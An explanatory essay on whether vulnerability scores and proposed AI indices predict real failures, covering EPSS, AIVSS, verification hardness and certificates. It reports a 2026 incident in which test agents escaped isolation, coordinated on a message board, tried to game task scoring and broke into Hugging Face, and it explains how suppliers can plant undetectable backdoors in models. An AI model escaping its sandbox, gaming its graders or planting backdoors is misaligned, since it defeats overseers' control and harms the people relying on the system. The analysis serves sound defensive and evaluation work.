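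CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely attackers are to exploit it. Security teams still often use it to decide what to fix first, so it is fair to ask how well it works for that.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) compared CVSS with a model fitted to records of which flaws attackers had exploited. Of the 6,550 flaws in the comparison, attackers exploited 276, or 4.2%. The table shows how many flaws a defender would have to fix to include 173 of those 276. The first row shows the expected result of fixing flaws at random.

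| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 2,773 | about 117 | 4.2% |
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 2,773 | 173 | 6.2% |
| Fix everything above an EPSS cut-off of 3.68% | 1,091 | 173 | 15.9% |

CVSS predicts which flaws will be exploited only slightly better than chance. A team that follows it fixes about 15 unexploited flaws for every exploited one. With EPSS, the team could fix the same number of exploited flaws with 61% less work.

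EPSS now estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS uses information such as the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw. The scores change daily as new information comes in.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested version 3 of EPSS by fixing the scores on 1 December 2022 and recording which flaws attackers exploited over the next 30 days. It reports an *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited with the share of exploited flaws that the system flagged. A perfect score is 1. Version 3 scored 0.728, the previous version scored 0.451, and CVSS scored 0.108 at its best cut-off.

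No AI vulnerability index has this kind of evidence. The evidence also shows that a score can improve a great deal once its designers have an outcome to fit it to. The weights in EPSS come from exploitation data, whereas those in CVSS and Kereopa-Yorke's combined score come from human judgement.

EPSS has weaknesses too. Outsiders can download its scores but can't reproduce them, because the organisation behind it doesn't share its data or model. Hellsten and colleagues summarise the results of *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, which compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft patched in 2024. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. Unrelated rankings would have shared about 0.5 on average, so the systems agree a little, but a company's priorities would depend heavily on which one it used.

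Among flaws in that study that attackers later exploited, only 19.9% ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no score at all before exploitation. The missing scores are a real gap, but even accurate probabilities can leave most exploited flaws with low scores. Suppose EPSS correctly gives 10,000 flaws a 1% chance of exploitation each and another 50 an 80% chance each. Attackers would exploit about 100 from the first group and 40 from the second, so most of the exploited flaws would have had low scores.

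A prediction fitted to typical attackers can also be wrong about an unusual one. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. EPSS gave very low scores to flaws in the kind of equipment found in substations, since criminals can't easily make money from them. But the 2015 attackers weren't after money, and a power company that fears a hostile government is defending against different attackers from those reflected in the data.

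### Scores proposed for AI

Several organisations have adapted CVSS to AI. The most developed scheme is probably OWASP's AIVSS, for AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates that version to March 2026. It starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how freely the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers past sessions. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. M is 1 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial safeguards and 0.67 with strong ones.

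In one of OWASP's examples, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. The flaw's CVSS score is 6.9, F is 7.5 and T is 0.97, so the agent's abilities add 2.26 points. With no safeguards, the final score is 9.2, which is Critical.

AIVSS has an advantage over SCI, LEAIS and NER because it takes the deployment into account. The agent that gained payroll access would get a higher F than the same agent confined to a test folder. But AIVSS scores one flaw in one setting, so it doesn't measure a whole system's vulnerability.

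With strong safeguards, the highest score the formula can give is 6.7, which is Medium, so no flaw can rate High, however disastrous it would be if the safeguards failed. Without safeguards, scores bunch together near the top. OWASP's examples start from CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.4, and all end up between 7.1 and 10. If F is 7.5 and T is 0.97, even a flaw with a CVSS score close to zero gets about 7.3, which is High.

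OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or read anything into small differences between them, because the scores aren't on an interval scale. It also calls the value of 0.67 provisional. Its contributors agreed on it by consensus and plan to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a rating for jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores four things from 0 to 3: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Version 1.0 is open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Because the first component compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the same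 jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026. That makes sense for deciding what to fix today, but it means ratings from different years can't be compared.

Some scores depend on what companies report about themselves. Security teams using RAID-AI, a free tool for assessing defences against ransomware attacks on AI systems, rate their own controls from 0 to 5. The tool doesn't independently verify their answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*. It may help a team find gaps, but a regulator couldn't use it to compare companies.

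There is little evidence that any of these scores track real harm. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) comes closest to providing it. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between its severity score and CVSS on 651 flaws, and of 0.58 between its score and the recorded cost of 87 AI incidents. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

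The first result shows only that the new score agrees with CVSS, which predicts exploitation poorly. The second is more interesting because the observed correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. With 87 incidents, the true correlation is probably between about 0.4 and 0.7. But every case in the sample is an incident, so the result can't show whether a high score means an incident is more likely. Incidents with a recorded cost may also be unusual.

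Disagreement with CVSS is even harder to interpret. *SkillVetBench* (2026) assessed add-on "skills" for AI agents. Skills that could expose data averaged only 1.84 out of 10 on CVSS, but a language model acting as judge still rated them suspicious. *SkillVetBench* treats this as the judge detecting dangers that CVSS misses. That may be right, but the judge could also be raising false alarms, and only a record of what the skills later did would settle it.

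### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Researchers know more about the related question of whether image classifiers that do well in laboratory tests also do well on unfamiliar images in ordinary use. In the laboratory, researchers blur or darken images, or alter them to fool the classifier. A *natural distribution shift* is a change in the inputs that nobody made on purpose to test the model. For example, a bank's cheque reader has to cope with creased paper, new kinds of pen and new cheque designs.

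The main study is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. More accurate classifiers tend to do better on almost any set of images, so comparing raw accuracy would make most measures look predictive. The researchers therefore estimated each classifier's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the standard test, then subtracted this estimate from the accuracy it actually achieved. If classifiers with 80% accuracy on the standard test usually get 70% on the new images, one that gets 73% has an *effective robustness* of 3 percentage points.

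By this measure, robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Only training on more diverse data helped with several natural shifts. A bank may therefore learn something from a high robust accuracy about how well its system resists forgers, but little about how well it reads creased cheques.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports more hopeful results. It presents a method for choosing sets of artificial changes that predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks do. So laboratory tests can be improved, but researchers still need to check whether a set matched to known shifts also predicts robustness to new ones.

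These studies are old, and they deal with accidents rather than attacks. For language-model agents, a comparison from 2026 suggests that behavior can differ greatly between testing and use. OpenAI measured how readily a model tries to break into the computer systems around it during a cybersecurity test. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, this tendency could be more than 100 times weaker than in the bare test. The bare test made the model look worse in this case, but the difference shows that the score depends on the setting as well as the model.

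OpenAI ran that comparison because some of its agents had already broken out of a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran many agents in isolated environments, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents weren't supposed to communicate with each other or reach the internet, but they did both, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it disclosed this the next day.

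METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated with the help of a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI's report describes them as searching for the answers online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

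The agents' environments were separate, but they all used the same internal service to download software, and that service had flaws nobody knew about. Nobody could have learned of those flaws from a CVSS or EPSS score, since both apply only to reported flaws. People also missed warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the service since May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced the alarm to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July but resumed cybersecurity testing two days later.

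The tasks were another problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible.

### Would SCI, LEAIS or NER have given a warning?

If OpenAI had computed all three of Kereopa-Yorke's measures in June 2026, a measure would have been useful only if its scores differed between the systems that caused the break-in and similar systems that didn't.

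SCI almost certainly wouldn't have. One internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, so they would probably have had similar scores, since SCI in practice depends mostly on file size. Computing SCI for the whole test environment wouldn't have helped much either, because a login shared by many agents is a serious weakness but adds almost nothing to the length of the environment's description.

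LEAIS measures how far a small change in the input can move the output. A message from another agent is hardly a small change, and OpenAI would have had to know that agents could send such messages to include them among the inputs. The formula also divides by the number of time steps, so a longer run gets a better score if the steepest slope stays the same. But OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its environment and join the message board.

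NER needs a list of what each player can do. OpenAI's staff believed the agents were isolated, so they would probably have left "ask another agent for help" off the list. The result would then have applied to a different game from the one the agents were playing.

Game theory could still have been useful. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for passing a task, and cheating works 1% of the time. If the agent can solve the task honestly 60% of the time, honest work is the best response. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so cheating is the best response. This analysis would have given a good reason to remove the impossible tasks, or to reward agents for reporting them.

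NER would make the agent with the strongest incentive to start cheating look the most secure. An agent that still worked honestly on an impossible task would be 1.41 away from its best response, the greatest possible distance between two strategies of this kind. In Kereopa-Yorke's estimate, a large distance counts as robustness.

The agents' behaviour did change beforehand. When OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common as the run went on. Charting that rate might have given a useful warning, but OpenAI searched for this pattern after it knew what had happened. To know whether the rate is a good predictor, we would also need to know how often it rose in training runs that didn't lead to an incident.

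One incident can't validate or refute an index. It can only show that the index couldn't have reflected what went wrong, which seems to be true of SCI here.

### Why AI failures are hard to count

The makers of EPSS could draw on a public catalogue of thousands of flaws and on sensors that detect when attackers use them, but AI has no similar catalogue or sensors yet.

One problem is that there are too few independent systems. Companies release many AI products, but a large share run on models from a handful of developers. If fifty products use the same model, a flaw in that model counts as one piece of evidence, not fifty.

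Companies also don't have to tell the public about most failures, and some never notice them. A company that searches carefully will find more failures and look worse than one that doesn't search. Even a well-documented incident takes a lot of work to understand. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the team had to rely heavily on AI agents it describes as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough independent inquiry would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, which requires access that few outsiders get.

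A count of incidents also means little unless we know how much people used the system. Suppose assistant A has 50 incidents in 100 million conversations, and assistant B has 5 in 1 million. B has fewer incidents but fails ten times as often per conversation. Developers rarely publish the number of conversations. Even that number wouldn't be enough, because attackers prefer popular assistants, where one successful method reaches far more victims. A may therefore face many more attempts per conversation than B, and an index that only tracked popularity would seem to predict incidents very well.

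Incident counts can also understate a risk because defenders work to block it. In OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, practitioners' votes determined 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents determined the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). *Prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, ranked first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP's explanation is that teams work so hard to block it that few attacks succeed.

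That is plausible, but it makes the ranking very hard to test. If many incidents would confirm that prompt injection is dangerous, and few would show only that people are defending against it, then no number of incidents could be evidence against the ranking. A test would need to measure how much effort each team puts into its defences and compare teams that differ. A published vulnerability index would have the same problem. If companies quickly fix every system with a bad score, those systems may fail less often than the rest, which would make a good index look useless.

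Finally, AI systems change quickly. Within a month, a developer may replace a model, rewrite its instructions or give it a new tool. If an incident occurs in March, a score from January may describe a system that nobody uses anymore. EPSS deals with change by updating its scores every day, but each update refers to the same flaw. With an AI system, it may be unclear whether the new version counts as the same system.

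### A study that could work

A reasonable first study would avoid most of these problems by using a controlled attack as the outcome instead of waiting for incidents.

The researchers would choose a large set of systems and record the exact version and settings of each. They would then compute SCI, LEAIS and NER, using definitions fixed in advance, and publish the values before anyone attacked the systems. This order matters because the three formulas leave open choices such as the units, the number of time steps and the list of players. Someone who could make those choices after seeing the results could probably make any of the scores fit.

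A separate team that hadn't seen the scores would attack every system under the same threat model and with the same budget. The outcome could be the computing power needed for the first confirmed success, with people checking successes by hand for the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues give. Unlike a yes-or-no result, this measure can distinguish between systems that all fail eventually.

The index would also have to predict the outcome better than a simple baseline, such as the model's size, its release date or its score on an ordinary test of ability. The researchers should check whether the index still predicts the outcome among systems of similar age and size, and say beforehand what result would count as a failure of the index.

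The number of systems they need depends on how strong a relationship they hope to detect. A standard approximation for a correlation r is

n ≈ (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse of the tanh function. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The last column of the table shows how often an index with that correlation would put two randomly chosen systems in the right order, if both the index and the outcome follow bell curves.

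| Correlation | Systems needed | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 29 | 67% |
| 0.3 | about 85 | 60% |
| 0.2 | about 194 | 56% |
| 0.1 | about 783 | 53% |

A study of 29 systems is quite feasible. But an index that is wrong about a third of pairs would be a poor basis for refusing a product a licence, and a study of that size would often miss a weaker relationship between scores and failures.

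The table also assumes that the systems are independent. Suppose researchers test 85 systems, 17 from each of five developers, and half of the variation in both the index and the outcome comes from differences between developers. Under the usual correction for grouped data, the 85 systems count as about nine independent ones. With nine systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance. It would be better to add more developers than to add more versions from the same ones, and to check whether the index also correlates with the outcome among systems from the same developer.

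Even a clear success would show only that the index predicts what a hired team can do. To link it to real failures, the researchers would then have to follow the same systems for several years and record incidents, usage and every version change. Serious incidents may be too rare for a quick answer. If 2% of systems have one each year, 85 systems will produce fewer than two a year on average. Regulators could help by requiring companies to report incidents along with usage, which would let researchers pool data from many more systems.

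Tests that produce no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each try, the chance of no failures in N independent tries is (1 − p)ᴺ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, so one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 3,000 clean tests of a cheque-reading agent, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the agent processes a million cheques a day, that is up to 1,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the bank would need three million tests without a failure.

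Those tests also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows how easily testers can be wrong about independence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to have no contact with each other. If nothing had visibly gone wrong, someone might have counted each agent as a separate successful trial. But the agents shared a service that let them communicate, so one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. For failures that can spread this way, the whole test was closer to a single trial.

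## Limits on what any computed score can show

Better records and larger studies would show which scores predict failures, but some limits would remain. An exact score may take too long to compute. A dishonest supplier may hide a flaw so well that no practical test can find it. And a score that tracks vulnerability today may stop doing so once companies' sales depend on it.

### The cost of exact answers

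A *ReLU network* is a common type of neural network whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Its output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, like a folded sheet of paper. *Verifying* such a network means proving that no permitted input produces a forbidden output. For example, a bank might ask whether any change of up to 8/255 per pixel can make the network read a particular 1 as a 7. This is easy to check on a single piece, but a network can have a huge number of pieces. One with a single hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 pieces if it has two inputs, about 19 trillion if it has ten, and about 10³⁰ if it has 784, one for each pixel of a small handwritten digit.

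Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that verification is *NP-hard* even with one hidden layer and one output. A method that quickly solved every case of an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve thousands of other problems, such as finding the best timetable for a school. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that in the worst case no method can do much better than checking the pieces one by one, provided the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. This is a stronger assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

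The Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, is also hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. According to Froese and colleagues, with two hidden layers it is NP-hard even to approximate it within any fixed factor, such as a million. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves a similar result for the constant around a single input, which is what a certificate for one cheque needs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that getting within about 5% is NP-hard even for networks that take only one number as input, though these networks have to be deep.

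Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in a different sense, because every finite game has one. In 2006, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding one is *PPAD-complete* for two players, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class where a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast way to find it. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in matching pennies, the standard method of linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly for the size of the table that lists every strategy and payoff. But for a cheque reader, that table would need a row for every possible classifier.

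All of these quantities can at least be computed in principle, unlike the Kolmogorov complexity in SCI.

### Useful bounds on particular systems

These worst-case theorems rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. They don't show that a particular cheque reader is hard to analyse.

A certificate can also use an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant instead of the exact value. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change gives such a bound, which is always valid but can be far too high. Suppose a network copies its input into two units and then subtracts one unit from the other. The output is always zero, so the true constant is zero. But each of the two layers can stretch a change by √2, so the calculated bound is 2. Overestimates also multiply across layers. If the bound for each of 50 layers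 is 20% too high, the bound for the whole network is about 9,100 times too high.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports limits between about 52,500 and 195,600 for versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs. One method in the comparison couldn't handle a network that large. If the right answer led by 10, the lowest of these limits would certify only changes smaller than about 0.0002, whereas changing one pixel's brightness by a single step is a change of 0.004.

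Engineers get better certificates by designing the network with certification in mind. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes ten years of work on layers with built-in limits on how much they can enlarge a change in their input. If no layer can enlarge a change, neither can the whole network, however deep it is. A certificate then takes one run of the network, the same as classifying the input, whereas CLEVER calculates 512,000 slopes for a single comparison without providing a guarantee.

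*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters. On ImageNet, it improves on earlier certified results by 8% for changes of size 1 in the L2 norm and by 3% for changes of size 36/255. These changes are small, since altering every colour value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 8/255 makes a change of about 12 in the same norm.

Certificates also reduce accuracy. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) covers networks that label every pixel of an image. One training setting controls the trade-off between accuracy and certificate size, and the developers had to accept lower accuracy on unaltered images to get certificates large enough to be useful.

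### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Most buyers have to judge a finished model as they receive it. A dishonest supplier could train a bank's cheque reader and then secretly sell a service to forgers. A forger would send a picture of a cheque, and the supplier would return an almost identical one that the reader will accept for whatever amount the forger wants. The hidden mechanism that makes this possible is a *backdoor*, and the secret number that operates it is its *key*.

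Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that the bank may be unable to discover such a backdoor. Their result leads to an argument against vulnerability indices:

1. Certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.
2. If so, a dishonest supplier can produce models that no efficient test can tell from honestly trained ones with noticeably more success than guessing.
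3. An index that is quick to compute can serve as such a test, because one can flag every model that scores above some cut-off. If 3% of honest models score above 8, almost exactly 3% of the tampered ones must too.
4. With the key, the supplier can slightly alter any input to make a tampered model give the answer he wants.
5. If the honest models are robust, the index therefore gives the same range of scores to models that nobody can fool and models that somebody can fool on every input.

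The second step depends on what testers can see. If they can only send the model inputs and look at its answers (*query access*), the result covers every kind of model. The supplier uses a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. He adds a signature checker to the cheque reader, and the checker looks for a message and a signature in the faintest details of the image. If the signature is valid, the reader gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one cheque on which the tampered reader behaves differently.

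*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working backdoor of this kind for image classifiers, though checking the signatures takes a lot of extra computation. A tester who examines the weights might also notice the signature checker.

A backdoor that stays hidden from testers with weight access is much harder to build. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that these testers can do everything testers with query access can do, and more. Goldwasser and colleagues have built one only for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The supplier uses the right data and training method but draws the weights from a rigged source. They look like ordinary random numbers but contain a pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of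 every hidden unit, which reverses the answer.

Later papers cover more realistic networks. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues start with any trained network and *obfuscate* it, which makes its workings unreadable without changing its answers (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024). Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues tamper with ordinary image classifiers after training and hide the changes under random noise (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa plant a backdoor that even a test with unlimited computing power is unlikely to detect (*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

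| Testers' access | Models covered | Main limitation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Any | The weights may reveal the backdoor | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Weights | One hidden layer with random first weights | Few products use such networks | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Weights | Any network, if honest suppliers obfuscate theirs too | Purely theoretical | Kalavasis and colleagues |
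| Weights | Trained image classifiers | The proof compares the tampered model with a noisy copy of the original | Choudhary and colleagues |
| Weights | Deep networks with a random first layer | The backdoor makes very different inputs look alike, instead of making small changes matter | Bogdanov and colleagues |

Choudhary and colleagues also tested their backdoor, which worked in more than 93% of attempts on CIFAR-10. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 at telling tampered models from clean ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A website that accepted every model that passed these detectors would accept tampered models almost as often as clean ones.

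The theory is less complete for language models. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their construction to these models in theory. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on language models whose triggers nobody can find efficiently, even with access to the weights. A tester might still detect that such a model contains a hidden mechanism.

### Objections to the backdoor argument

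The argument assumes a malicious trainer, so it doesn't show that ordinary models contain hidden flaws or that an index can't rank honestly trained models correctly. A developer comparing two versions of her own model can largely ignore it, but a regulator can't, because a pass mark has to work for dishonest companies too.

The weight-access result from 2022 also has a weakness in the fifth step. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the networks with rigged random numbers, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Since no efficient test can tell the honest networks from the rigged ones, the same search should work on the honest ones, and an index that rated both as easy to fool would be correct.

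The argument is also consistent with the certificates described earlier. A valid certificate can never cover a change that a backdoor exploits. An efficient method that certified untampered models against such changes would therefore also detect tampering, because tampered models would fail it. So wherever an undetectable backdoor exists, no efficient method can certify untampered models against changes of that size. The networks of Brau and colleagues avoid the problem because their design allows certificates, and anyone with the weights can check that a network follows the design.

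The 2022 weight-access backdoor requires rigged random numbers, so a bank could also guard against it during training by supplying its own random numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training alone. This precaution also helps less if the bank relies on the supplier to choose the training method.

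Users can remove some backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. This procedure fails at most 45% of the time, so repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted the program's answer for x and y gains nothing, because the user never requests that answer.

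This works for addition because the answer to one question follows from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some functions of zeros and ones, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that reading cheques has this kind of structure.

Another remedy is to add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. The 2022 paper shows that this can neutralise a backdoor if the bank knows how large the supplier's alterations can be. But a supplier who knows how much noise the bank adds can plan for larger alterations. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that he can also corrupt all the answers around a chosen input, so that averaging them doesn't help.

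The bank could also check each cheque as it arrives instead of inspecting the model in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse a game in which a random input triggers the backdoor and the defender has to recognise that input. They prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the model belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for computer programs in general, which large neural networks can imitate.

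### When a score becomes a target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them to control the economy. *Goodhart's law* now usually refers to the broader claim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A company can report an inflated score without any dishonesty. Suppose it trains 100 versions of a cheque reader that are all equally hard to fool, but random error in the test makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company submits the version with the best score, that score will be about 5 points too high on average. A regulator can reduce this effect by testing the chosen version again.

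Repeating the test doesn't help if the company has optimised for a fault in the test. Training a network against one attack rewards it for correctly classifying the images that the attack produces. The network can do this by becoming robust, or by changing its slopes so that the attack no longer finds harmful alterations. The network that Gomes trained against a simple attack did the second. Its score under that attack improved, but AutoAttack still fooled it every time.

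A company that wanted to cheat could do the same on purpose, for example by adding a rounding step like the one in Goodfellow's staircase, or by rescaling the output to lower LEAIS.

Regulators can make it harder for developers to tune products to the test by using attacks that developers haven't seen, or by hiring a team to design new attacks for each product. But if the test changes every year, it is hard to say whether this year's products are safer than last year's. Certificates are better targets, because a company that increases the share of inputs with a valid certificate has ruled out more attacks, whatever its motives. It may still neglect everything that the certificate doesn't cover. If a standard rewarded only resistance to small changes in pixels, companies would have little reason to spend money on preventing attackers from tampering with the training data.

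### What failed attacks can't prove

One successful attack proves that a system is insecure under a given threat model, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is secure. A secure system must resist every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of.

Statistical testing doesn't remove this asymmetry. An upper bound on the failure rate, such as one in 1,000 after 3,000 clean tests, applies only to inputs like those tested, and a forger doesn't choose inputs at random. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple backdoor that a random input triggers with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where the supplier chooses n. If n is 128, a tester trying a billion random inputs per second would need about 10²² years on average to trigger it. The reader's failure rate on random inputs would be practically zero, but a customer with the key could trigger the backdoor on the first try.

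An index based on failed attacks can show how much effort testers spent without success, which is useful when attackers have similar skills and budgets.

Certificates are the main exception, because they rest on a proof about the network rather than a search for failures. Suppose a bank tests 1,000 randomly chosen cheques and gets certificates for 600 of them, covering changes of up to 1 in the L2 norm. As long as the deployed software matches the mathematics, no forger can make the network misread any of those 600 with a change within that limit, whatever his skill or computing power. The bank can also estimate that between 57% and 63% of similar cheques would get a certificate. But a forger can choose which cheque to alter, so he will look for one without a certificate or make a larger change.
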